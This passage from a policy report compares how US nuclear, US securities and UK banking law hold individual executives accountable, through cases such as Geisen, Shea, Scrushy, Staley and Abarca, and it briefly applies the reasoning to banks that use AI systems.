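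Geisen had been barred for more than three and a half of the five years when a majority of the board set the ban aside in August 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2010) affirmed that decision a year later.

Geisen was found guilty beyond a reasonable doubt but cleared in an NRC proceeding that required less proof, because the two tribunals had to decide different things about his state of mind. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if Geisen had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC's rule requires actual knowledge, so deliberate ignorance is not enough. A battery executive who hears of a serious fire problem and chooses not to open the file might therefore go to prison yet keep the right to work in the industry.

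Geisen then asked the government for more than $250,000 in legal fees. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) refused the request, holding that the law on recovering such costs did not cover the case and that, in any event, the staff's position had been substantially justified. The ruling also describes an indemnification agreement in which the company promised to pay for a lawyer unless it later decided that Geisen had engaged in deliberate misconduct. The company had told him that his performance fell below expectations but was not deliberately wrong. An employee with such an agreement depends on the company's judgment to fund his defence, even though he might be able to implicate its senior managers.

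### The Tennessee Valley Authority orders

In August 2020 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to fine the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that runs three nuclear plants, $606,942. They also banned one executive for five years and issued a formal notice of violation to another manager. *NRC Fines TVA More Than $600,000 for Discrimination Violations* (NRC, 2020) states that two former employees had suffered reprisals after raising concerns about a chilled work environment, one where people hesitate to report safety problems for fear of retaliation.

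The banned executive was Joseph Shea, then vice-president of regulatory affairs. In March 2018 Erin Henderson, a director who reported to Shea, complained that five employees were harassing her, including Beth Wetzel, a manager on her team. In May Wetzel wrote to Shea that Henderson had a history of using company processes as "punitive and retaliatory tools".

Shea passed the email to TVA's lawyers, who were already investigating Henderson's complaint. They concluded that Wetzel's accusations were unfounded and that making them broke company policy and federal law. Shea then took the proposal to dismiss Wetzel to an internal board that checked personnel decisions for retaliation, and the board approved it. TVA put Wetzel on paid leave in October 2018 and dismissed her in January 2019.

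Shea told the NRC that he had dismissed Wetzel for being disrespectful to Henderson. But the lawyers' examples of disrespect were that she had raised concerns in an interview with them and told Shea she feared reprisals, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Joseph Shea, Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (2020). The company's evidence of misconduct was largely conduct that the law protects. Shea admitted that he had never spoken to Wetzel about the alleged disrespect. The NRC staff made the ban immediate, citing the breadth of Shea's influence at TVA.

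Shea asked the licensing board to lift the ban before a full hearing. The staff needed only adequate evidence at this stage, a standard similar to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. Two of the three judges still ruled for Shea, in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020). They held that the staff had to show Shea knew the dismissal would break the employee protection rule, not just that he knew the rule existed. According to *Nuclear Employer Alert*, a law firm's newsletter, Shea had spent ten years as a division director at the NRC, so there was little doubt that he knew the rule.

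The legal advice and the review board's approval counted heavily in Shea's favour. The staff called them "window dressing", but the majority found no evidence that either review was a sham.

Judge Froehlich dissented, arguing that the staff had to show only that the dismissal was intentional and that the person responsible understood, or should have understood, the duty to comply. He pointed out that the NRC's own 1991 examples of deliberate misconduct included a supervisor who dismisses an employee for raising safety concerns. The documents also contained warnings that the dismissal was connected to protected activity. His test would have made it much easier to hold managers liable for retaliation, but some who honestly relied on legal advice would also have been punished.

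The commissioners sided with the majority in January 2021, and a week later the staff withdrew the whole order. Nobody ever held a full hearing on whether Shea had retaliated against Wetzel.

TVA contested its fine separately. *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021) reports that the board dismissed three of the four alleged violations in November 2021. The article, by Pillsbury, a law firm that represented TVA, presents the ruling as a victory for employers. The board held that a manager's complaint about an employee, the company's investigation of it, and a reasonable period of paid leave are not in themselves punishments under the employee protection rule, because they do not worsen the employee's pay or conditions. The staff had argued that an action counted as punishment if it might dissuade a reasonable worker from speaking up.

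Five days later the staff dropped the fourth violation and the fine, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) closed the case. The ruling also weakened the basis for the notice against Henderson, because her complaint was one of the acts the staff had treated as retaliation.

The outcome leaves the nuclear and aviation rules different. In aviation, a manager who shouts at an inspector may be liable for interference even if the inspector's job doesn't change. Under the nuclear employee protection rule, shouting may not be a violation unless it affects the inspector's conditions of work.

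### Why the sanctions mostly stopped below the top

Juries convicted only an engineer and a middle manager over Davis-Besse. Shea, a vice-president, was more senior, but his ban lasted only five months. None of these three orders relied on section 206, the rule Congress wrote for directors and officers.

One reason is that engineers write the inspection records and draft the letters, and managers like Geisen sign the approval sheets, so investigators can connect them to a particular false statement. Senior executives are often far removed from this work, as the Yates memorandum warned prosecutors. Since the deliberate misconduct rule requires actual knowledge, the NRC has a stronger case against the people closest to the facts. Senior managers may also not have known about the false statements, in which case the rule should not punish them.

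Retaliation is different because a senior manager often makes the final decision to dismiss someone. It was not hard to prove who acted in Shea's case, but the internal reviews protected him by giving him grounds to believe that the dismissal was lawful. That result is reasonable if the reviews are honest. A dishonest review, however, lets a company shield its executives and leaves the NRC to prove bad faith from records that the company's own lawyers helped to create.

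Section 206 requires executives to report the defects they learn about, and Part 21 requires companies to have procedures for informing them. But neither makes an executive personally liable for failing to ask about defects.

### Changes since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. In June 2026 Part 21 still contained the executives' duty to report, the deadlines and the penalties.

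The amendments up to then were modest. In December 2025 the NRC set an expiry date of 8 January 2027 for the section that lets only its General Counsel issue binding interpretations of Part 21, though it may extend that date by up to five years. In March 2026 it extended Part 21 to reactors licensed under Part 53, a new set of licensing rules. The reporting provisions for those reactors in the Code of Federal Regulations keep the two-day deadline and the executive's personal responsibility, and allow the first notice to be sent by email. These provisions predate the November deadline, so the final rewritten rules may differ.

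## Company accounts: the US ban on pressing auditors and the signed statement by the chief executive

Nuclear law punishes an executive who learns of a defect and hides it, but not one who never asks. US law on company accounts tries to close that gap. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign a statement with every quarterly and annual report, vouching for the figures and for the system that should alert them to problems. A separate rule forbids officers and directors from pressuring or misleading the auditors, the outside accountants who check the figures.

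Both rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Congress passed it after the energy trader Enron collapsed and the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding billions of dollars in costs. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of both companies.

### The ban on pressing auditors

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits any officer or director of a company that issues securities from taking any action to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an outside accountant auditing its accounts. Rule 13b2-2(b), which took effect in June 2003, implements the section, and the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) explains how the agency interprets it.

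The rule covers more people than the aviation law on interference, which applies only to supervisory employees. It covers officers, board members and anyone acting under their direction. Officers include the president, vice-presidents, the treasurer, the controller and anyone who does an equivalent job. The SEC interprets "direction" more broadly than supervision, so the rule can apply to a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at a finance director's request, or to a lawyer who pressures the auditor to accept a bad accounting treatment.

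Several commenters wanted the SEC to require fraudulent intent for all four forbidden acts. The SEC refused, and moved the word "fraudulently" to the end of the list to make clear that it applies only to "influence".

| Forbidden act | What it covers | Mental state for the act |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | Compelling the auditor through pressure, threats or intimidation | Deliberate, but not necessarily fraudulent |
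| Manipulate | Compelling the auditor through trickery or similar means | Deliberate, but not necessarily fraudulent |
| Mislead | Giving the auditor false or incomplete information | Negligence is enough |
| Fraudulently influence | Influencing the auditor in other ways | Fraudulent intent |

For all four acts, the SEC must also show that the person knew or should have known that the act, if it worked, could make the accounts materially misleading. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is looser than the statute's requirement that the person act "for the purpose of" making the accounts misleading. The SEC justified the change with the example of an officer who stops an auditor from carrying out a check because he is embezzling money. His purpose is to hide the theft, and the misleading accounts are only a side effect, so he might escape liability under the statute's wording.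 The statute's text supports the commenters who objected, and a defendant could still argue that the SEC went further than Congress allowed.

An officer can break the rule even if the auditor does not give in. The rule can apply before the job begins, for example if a director offers to hire an accounting firm on condition that it approves improper accounts. It can also apply after the job ends, while the firm is deciding whether to withdraw an old report.

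The SEC's examples of improper influence include:

- offering the auditor a future job;
- threatening to cancel a contract because the auditor objects to the company's accounting;
- trying to have a partner removed from the audit for the same reason;
- giving the auditor a misleading legal analysis.

The accounting rule can cover pressure that is applied politely. A discreet job offer to an auditor can break it, but would be hard to describe as "blatant or egregious", the test in aviation law. The SEC also accepted that verbal abuse, artificial time pressure and slow answers to the auditor's questions could break the rule in some circumstances.

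The rule has a large gap as a model for protecting safety staff. The SEC declined to extend it to a company's internal auditors, except where the outside auditor relies on their work, so it would usually not protect an employee in the position of a Boeing unit member. It also covers only financial statements, so it would not protect someone hired to audit the safety of an AI company. Investors cannot sue officers under section 303, because only the SEC can bring a civil case under it.

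The cases the SEC cited when it adopted the rule were about false information, not threats. In 1995 it found that two suppliers, Terry Kuntz and Richard Scheer, had provided a letter and invoices that helped the company Assix record false revenue and deceive its auditors. In 2000 it acted against Ronald Davies over the accounts of the company Hybrid, whose sales staff had hidden a side letter from its management and auditors. When Hybrid and its auditors asked for confirmation that a customer had no right to return goods, Davies gave a misleading answer, despite having information that should have alerted him to the letter. A threat made in conversation may be harder to prove than a false document, because the only evidence may be two people's conflicting memories.

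### What the officers sign

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it. They must also certify that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood or omission and presents the company's finances fairly. They then vouch for the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its records accurate. The officers state that they:

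- are responsible for the controls, and have designed them so that other people in the company bring material information to them;
- have evaluated the controls within the previous 90 days and reported their conclusions;
- have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in them.

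The words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify the statements about the figures but not those about the controls. A chief executive who says nobody mentioned a problem must therefore explain why the control system he or she certified did not bring it to light. Section 302 contains no penalty of its own, and the SEC enforces it in civil cases through Rule 13a-14.

Section 906, a criminal law, requires the same two officers to certify in a separate statement that the report complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. According to the U.S. Code, an officer who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. For an officer who signs "willfully" with the same knowledge, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. The text leaves unclear what wilfulness adds to knowledge. A careless officer commits no crime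 under either provision, but one who deliberately avoids the truth might be convicted if the judge gives the jury an instruction like the one in Geisen's trial.

Under section 304 of the Act, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must repay a year's bonuses and other incentive pay, and any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The wording does not require the misconduct to be their own.

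### HealthSouth's finance chief signs

HealthSouth was an Alabama company that ran rehabilitation clinics across the United States. From 1996 its managers inflated its profits by about $2.7 billion. They called the gap between the real earnings and Wall Street's expectations "the hole", and the false entries they filled it with "dirt".

On 5 August 2002, six days after the Act became law, HealthSouth's finance chief, Weston Smith, said he would resign rather than certify the next report, according to testimony by William Owens, another senior executive, described in the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth's Alleged Coverup Detailed*. Owens said that he and the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, then agreed to end the fraud, blame the fall in profits on new Medicare rules, and move Smith to a division with clean accounts. Smith changed his mind after a meeting with Scrushy. *Ex-Finance Chief Says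 Scrushy Intimidated*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Scrushy told him they had all ridden in together in this pickup truck and would all ride out on it.

Smith signed on 14 August. The report overstated HealthSouth's cash by more than $300 million and its total assets by about $1.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003). In March 2003 Smith agreed to plead guilty to fraud, conspiracy and false certification. Officials believed the case was the first of its kind. A judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million, according to Accounting Today's *HealthSouth Whistleblower Gets Jail Time*. The SEC also sued Smith and Owens, seeking fines and orders barring them from serving as officers or directors of public companies.

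Prosecutors charged Owens with false certification, along with Malcolm McVay, who signed the following quarter's report as finance chief. In McVay's case, the Department of Justice alleged that accounting staff had created false documents to give to HealthSouth's auditors. Rule 13b2-2 covers this kind of deception, but the prosecutors used the broader criminal fraud laws, which carry prison terms.

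### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The Department of Justice's *HealthSouth Founder and Former CEO Richard Scrushy Charged* (2003) describes an 85-count indictment, which alleged that he had knowingly signed a false report for the third quarter of 2002 and had controlled his staff by threatening them, keeping them under surveillance and reading their emails. HealthSouth paid him about $267 million between 1996 and 2002.

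By the time the jury decided the case, there were 36 counts, only one of them for false certification. All five finance chiefs who had worked under Scrushy testified against him. His lawyers said the five had run the fraud, lied to him for years and hidden it to win promotions and raises. Scrushy did not testify. On 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on every count, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*.

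Some lawyers blamed the trial's location in Birmingham, where Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist. Coffee told the Los Angeles Times (*Hometown Victory for Scrushy*, 2005) that a jury in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. But the certification charge also had a weakness that would have existed anywhere. To convict, the jurors had to believe that Scrushy knew the report was false, and they had just rejected the evidence that he took part in the fraud. Nobody disputed that he had vouched for the figures, but his signature did not prove that he knew they were false.

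Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, had also claimed not to know about his subordinates' fraud, and a jury convicted him the same year. So prosecutors can defeat a claim of ignorance, but they do it with evidence from inside the company. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* suggests that a certification charge against Ebbers would probably have added just one more guilty count.

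### How often the authorities use the certifications

There appears to be no published total of prosecutions under section 906. At least four people were charged under it in the HealthSouth case alone: Smith, Owens, McVay and Scrushy. After that, the offence seems to have mattered little in the largest cases. In CNNMoney's *Why no jail time for Wall Street* (2010), Jim Chanos, an investor who had spotted Enron's problems early, said that by June 2010 prosecutors had not used the Act in any major case arising from the financial crisis.

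Better figures exist for the SEC's civil cases. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) found in *Unflexed Muscle* that enforcement against the leaders of S&P 500 companies was almost nonexistent. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under Rule 13a-14 from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. In more than two decades, it has apparently brought one case based only on a knowingly false certification and none based only on a negligent one.

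These numbers are very small compared with the number of signatures. The Act covered about 15,000 public companies in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. If each company filed four reports a year, there would have been 60,000 reports a year, each signed by two officers.

Steinberg and Steinberg call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice, since the rule covers negligence and such cases should be easy to win. Another possible reason is that negligence is harder to prove at a large company, where the chief executive can point to several layers of people who checked the figures first. Most of the officers the SEC pursues run small companies, which fits both explanations.

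### What a signature changes, and what it costs

HealthSouth provides some of the best evidence that a signature affects behaviour. Smith had taken part in the fraud for years, and he threatened to leave because he had to certify the accounts under a law with long prison terms. He later named the Act as one of his main reasons for refusing to continue, according to The Observer's *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics* (2014). His threat forced his superiors to discuss ending the fraud, and the company announced a large cut in its earnings. Smith testified under a plea deal, so he had reason to present himself well, but Owens gave a similar account. Even so, Smith signed accounts he knew were false. His case shows that having to sign can frighten someone who knows about a problem, but not that it makes an ignorant executive look for one.

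*How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms' Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that the Act made companies more likely to replace their chief executive when they had to correct their published earnings. No rule required this, but investors and others had come to expect it. The study looked at the Act as a whole, however, and the chief executive's signed statement was only one of many changes.

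By contrast, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that certification did not sway investors (Florida State University, 2007). Haslem's explanation was that investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad. This is good evidence that investors learned little from the signatures, but weaker evidence about how managers behaved. They might have checked their accounts more carefully before signing without any effect on the share price.

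Critics also complain about paperwork. Cunningham (2025) told a House committee that the Act had become a costly system that often puts process ahead of performance. He mainly criticized section 404(b), which requires an outside auditor to report on a company's internal controls, but he wanted regulators to give officers' certifications more weight. Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, went further and argued that all of the Act's corporate governance rules should be optional.

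Chief executives who must certify the accounts commonly ask controllers and division heads to sign similar statements to them. This moves the checking to people who know whether the figures are right, and makes it harder for head office to set a target and stay out of the details, as it did in the companies Coffee described. But the chief executive can also produce the signed statements later as proof of care, much as the review board's approval helped Shea. A chief executive who believes a division head's false statement lacks the knowledge that section 906 requires.

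## Banks: the United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for British banks on 7 March 2016, a named senior manager answers for each main part of a bank's business, and regulators can fine that person for running it carelessly. Two regulators enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets.

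### Why Parliament replaced the old rules

In the 2008 financial crisis the government spent £37 billion rescuing Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS, according to New Law Journal. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, began investigating HBOS in March 2009. In 2012 it fined Peter Cummings, HBOS's head of corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him from senior banking jobs. Littleton Chambers, a group of barristers, notes that he was the only executive on the board to face such a penalty, although the regulators' report held the board ultimately responsible for the bank's failure.

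Andrew Green, who reviewed the Authority's decisions, found its process inadequate and recommended that its successors consider investigating other former HBOS managers. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he did not dispute anything material in Green's report.

In July 2012, after it emerged that banks had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013). In a passage quoted by the New Statesman (2013), the Commission said executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who could not plead ignorance claimed that everyone had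 taken part in the decision, which the Commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel. The FCA agreed that there was often little realistic prospect of action against senior individuals.

The regime requires a written list of each manager's responsibilities, which makes it harder for a manager to blame a committee. Managers also have a duty to take reasonable steps, so one who did not know about a problem may still be liable.

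### How the regime assigns responsibility

A bank must get a regulator's approval before it puts anyone in a senior management role. It must first satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers competence and personal characteristics. The regulators can refuse, attach conditions or approve the person for a limited time. The bank must also check every year whether a regulator might have grounds to withdraw its approval.

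The bank submits a statement of responsibilities with each application, setting out the parts of the business the candidate will manage. It must send a revised statement if those duties change significantly. A regulator that later finds a breach can therefore look up who was in charge of that area, instead of having to work this out from emails and minutes.

The bank itself must certify each year that employees below senior manager level who could seriously harm the bank or its customers are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules apply to employees at every level, with additional rules for senior managers. HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021), a memorandum to Parliament, describes the grounds on which the regulators can act.

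| Ground | Who can be liable | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conduct rules | Employees and senior managers | For example, a lack of integrity, or a lack of due skill, care and diligence |
| Senior manager conduct rules | Senior managers | For example, a failure to take reasonable steps to make their area comply, or to tell the regulators something they would reasonably expect to know |
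| Involvement in the bank's breach | Employees and senior managers | The person was knowingly concerned in the breach |
| Duty of responsibility | Senior managers | The bank broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Crime of causing a bank to fail | Senior managers | The manager knew of the risk and behaved far below the expected standard, and the bank failed |

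The regulators can fine people, censure them publicly and ban them from the industry. Fines depend on income, and for most misconduct the FCA starts with 0 to 40 percent of what the person earned from the job, according to how serious the breach was. The US fine for interference in aviation has a fixed maximum instead. The British regulators have six years to act from when they learn of the misconduct, which is longer than the FAA has.

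### Reasonable steps, and who has to prove them

Under the 2013 law that created the regime, a senior manager was guilty of misconduct if the bank broke a rule in the manager's area, unless the manager proved they had taken reasonable steps to avoid it. This became known as the reverse burden of proof. The Commission had strongly recommended it, and the government and both regulators supported it.

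On 15 October 2015, less than five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reverse burden of proof. The government delayed the relevant provisions so that it never took effect, and a 2016 Act replaced it with the present duty of responsibility. The regulators must now prove that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

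Suppose a bank's mortgage division breaks the lending rules for a year, and its head keeps no record of any checks. Under the original law, the FCA would have needed to prove only that the breach happened in her division. She would then have had to show that she took reasonable steps, which would be difficult without records. Under the current law, the FCA must prove that she did not do what a reasonable head of mortgages would have done. The FCA could still lose, though her lack of records may count against her.

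The original version, which put the burden of proof on managers, had a practical advantage, because a manager is usually better placed than the regulator to explain what she did. It also gave managers a strong reason to keep records, but a careful manager with poor paperwork could be punished. David Heffron of the law firm Pinsent Masons told its news service, Out-Law, that many bankers would be relieved by the change but that it was too early for them to relax. The burden of proof had moved to the regulator, but the standard of conduct was the same.

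### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The Commission also asked for a crime of reckless misconduct in running a bank. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* is narrower. It applies to a senior manager who takes or agrees to a decision that causes the bank to fail, or who does not take available steps to prevent that decision. Prosecutors must prove that:

- the manager was aware of a risk that carrying out the decision might cause the failure;
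- the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position;
- carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, with an unlimited fine.

The section deals with the Orient Express defence, because managers cannot escape liability simply by showing that others also agreed to the decision. But managers could still protect themselves by staying ignorant, since a manager who was unaware of the risk commits no crime. A manager who gambles with a bank also commits no crime under this section if the bank survives. Causation could be difficult to prove too, since banks often fail after a long series of decisions and an outside shock.

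Prosecutors had not used the offence by December 2021. HM Treasury reported that no bank or building society had entered insolvency since the end of 2014, so there may have been nobody to charge.

### Jes Staley and the anonymous letter

James "Jes" Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In June 2016 a board member received an anonymous letter, signed "John Q. Public", from someone claiming to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter raised concerns about a senior employee whom Staley had brought to the bank, and about how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The following account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018).

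Staley thought the letter was a malicious attack by someone outside Barclays and might make it harder to hire people from competitors. A second letter with similar allegations arrived on 24 June, apparently from a group of Barclays employees. Staley recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect the people who wrote it, and he did not try to identify them. But on 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the first letter.

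The next day senior colleagues, including the head of compliance and the general counsel, told Staley not to. They said the letters might count as whistleblowing, in which case he should not get involved. He accepted the advice, and the security team stopped.

On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the department was no longer treating the first letter as whistleblowing. He did not check, and he did not mention that he planned to resume the search. On 11 July he told the security team that he had clearance. Through contacts in the United States, the team learned when and where the sender had bought the postage and what it cost, and then tried to get video footage of the purchase. The team gave up in early August without identifying anyone.

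Barclays' board learned of the search in early 2017 and reported it to the regulators, who found that Staley had broken the rule requiring due skill, care and diligence, but not the rule requiring integrity. In the FCA's view, a reasonable chief executive would have seen that he had a conflict of interest, since the letter was partly about him, and would have kept his distance from the investigation. He would also have asked the compliance department directly whether he could look for the author. Because the two letters were so similar, he would have realised that finding the person who wrote the first could expose whoever wrote the second.

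At the time, Barclays' policy protected only employees, and the rules requiring banks to protect any whistleblower did not take effect until September 2016. Neither fact helped Staley, because the regulators relied on the general duty of care. They also held him to a higher standard than other employees because he was chief executive. His misunderstanding, which made the breach negligent rather than deliberate, might have cleared him under the actual-knowledge test in US nuclear law.

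The FCA put Staley's annual income at £4,589,049 and set the penalty at 10 percent, the second of its five levels, because he had acted negligently, made no profit and caused little or no loss to customers. The PRA did the same. After a 30 percent discount for settling early, he owed £642,430, about 14 percent of a year's income, with £321,200 going to the FCA and £321,230 to the PRA. At the top level, the FCA's penalty alone would have started at about £1.8 million.

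The Staley case was the first under the regime, according to the FCA. He kept his job. The regulators did not fine Barclays, but until the end of 2020 it had to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing, including any attempt to identify an anonymous author. The senior managers responsible for its whistleblowing systems had to attest personally that those systems were sound.

### Staley's second case

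Staley's next case concerned a letter that Barclays sent the FCA in October 2019, with his approval, about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The letter was misleading about the nature of the relationship and about when the two men were last in contact.

In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1,812,000 and ban him from senior roles. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, which in June 2025 reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92 but left the ban in place. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) records that he breached three rules, which required him to act with integrity, be open with the regulator, and disclose information it would reasonably expect to receive.

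The FCA argued that he had approved the letter recklessly. Recklessness would not be enough under the US aviation law on false statements. The disclosure rule also has no fixed list of facts to report, so a senior manager can break it by keeping a serious problem from the regulators, even without saying anything false.

The ban covers senior management and other roles with significant influence at any firm the regulators authorise, but it does not stop Staley from working in finance at a lower level. The final notice came nearly six years after the letter, and he had left Barclays by then.

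### Carlos Abarca and the failed computer migration

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had been part of Lloyds Banking Group and still used Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of the Spanish arm of SABIS before he joined TSB.

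TSB moved most of its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking and technology in the branches failed. The failures affected 1.9 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The PRA and FCA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

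Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him accountable for TSB's technology, and he had also taken responsibility for its relationship with SABIS. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) could therefore address whether he had taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, as one of the senior manager conduct rules required, without having to establish who was in charge.

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts. In October 2017 TSB's chief risk officer warned the board that the bank still could not see the full risks of this arrangement. A report that month, which Abarca helped to produce, found problems with each of the services that had already moved to the new platform, some of them caused by faults that testing had missed. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

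On 5 April 2018 SABIS sent Abarca a letter about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS expected no cause for concern. Three of its four most important suppliers had confirmed their readiness a day after SABIS asked. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system. Three of the four confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests.

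Abarca did not ask for an updated letter once the remaining tests were complete. On 17 April he gave the board a written statement that SABIS was ready, adding that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The SABIS letter was not in the board's papers, so the directors could not see its caveats. The following day the board considered a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead.

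The PRA found that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions, and that Abarca had relied on it too heavily without investigating or challenging it. He also could not rely on the contracts with suppliers, because senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities. In the PRA's view, his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a person in his position. A manager does not fail that test merely because another approach would have worked better.

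A regulator that already knows a project failed may judge earlier decisions too harshly, but the steps the PRA identified were available to Abarca at the time and would have taken fairly little effort. He could have asked SABIS for an updated letter, questioned it about the unfinished tests, and shown the board the original letter. In his favour, he had helped to postpone the migration in September 2017, and consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the programme. The PRA also accepted that he and TSB had always intended to wait until the bank was ready.

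The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, and it did not announce a ban. It set the penalty at £116,600, which was 15 percent of his £777,357 income in the year before the migration, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. The fine came five years after the migration and was about a tenth of that income.

Signed assurances from subordinates can help a US chief executive accused of false certification, but SABIS's assurance did not protect Abarca because he had not tested it.

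### How often the regulators have used the regime

HM Treasury reported that by December 2021 the regulators had brought several cases since the regime began, but only one concerned conduct after it took effect. That was Staley's first case. HM Treasury did not count investigations that ended without a penalty. Abarca was fined in 2023, and Staley received a second penalty in 2025.

If there were no others, three penalties against two people is very few for a regime that has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. Cases move slowly, which explains part of the low number up to 2021. The figures are not enough to tell whether managers behaved better or the regulators rarely pursued them.

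In 2016 the FCA found that firms had made good progress in putting the regime in place, although some problems remained. It reviewed banks again in 2019, and the PRA published an evaluation in December 2020. A review of whether firms have adopted the required procedures cannot establish whether managers take more care.

Firms told the authorities that the regime was broadly effective but that approvals, certification and administration were unnecessarily burdensome, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) similarly reports a widespread wish to simplify the regime without undermining its benefits. Firms have an obvious reason to complain about paperwork, so their support for the basic idea is some evidence in its favour, although it is opinion rather than a measurement of conduct.

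### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA consulted on changes to the regime. All three aim to halve the burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

The regulators published the first set of changes on 22 April 2026, and most took effect two days later. The changes affect the rules on criminal record checks, statements of responsibilities, certification and references, among others, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). They also affect the "other overall responsibility" role, the category that covered Abarca's post.

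The second set requires Parliament to amend the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The government proposes to cut the deadline for deciding senior managers' applications from three months to two. This would make little difference to most applicants, because the FCA was already deciding 94.7 percent of applications within two months (FCA, 2026) and the PRA 98 percent.

The remaining reforms should be judged mainly by how they change the statements of responsibilities. Shorter forms and faster approvals need not weaken accountability, but vaguer statements would make it easier for managers to blame one another again.

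### Who answers when a bank uses AI

The PRA's reasoning in Abarca's case would also apply to a bank that buys an AI system. Suppose a bank uses an outside developer's model to decide on loans, and the developer writes that it expects the remaining tests to go well. The manager responsible for the supplier would have to ask for the results instead of just passing that assurance to the board, and check again if the model made mistakes in early use.

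It may be less clear which manager is responsible for an AI system. The head of lending might use a model that the technology chief bought, and a third manager might oversee outsourcing. TSB had split responsibility for outsourcing between two senior managers, but its documents made clear that Abarca was responsible for SABIS. A bank that has not decided who is responsible for its AI systems would leave the regulators with the problem that the regime was meant to solve.

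## Consumer products: prison for executives who did not report a fire hazard

US consumer product law imposes a duty to report dangerous products, and an executive who deliberately breaks it can go to prison. In June 2025 two executives of Gree USA, whose dehumidifiers caught fire, became the first people sentenced to prison for deliberately failing to report. The duty is narrower than that of British senior managers, who must tell their regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

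### What companies must report, and how fast

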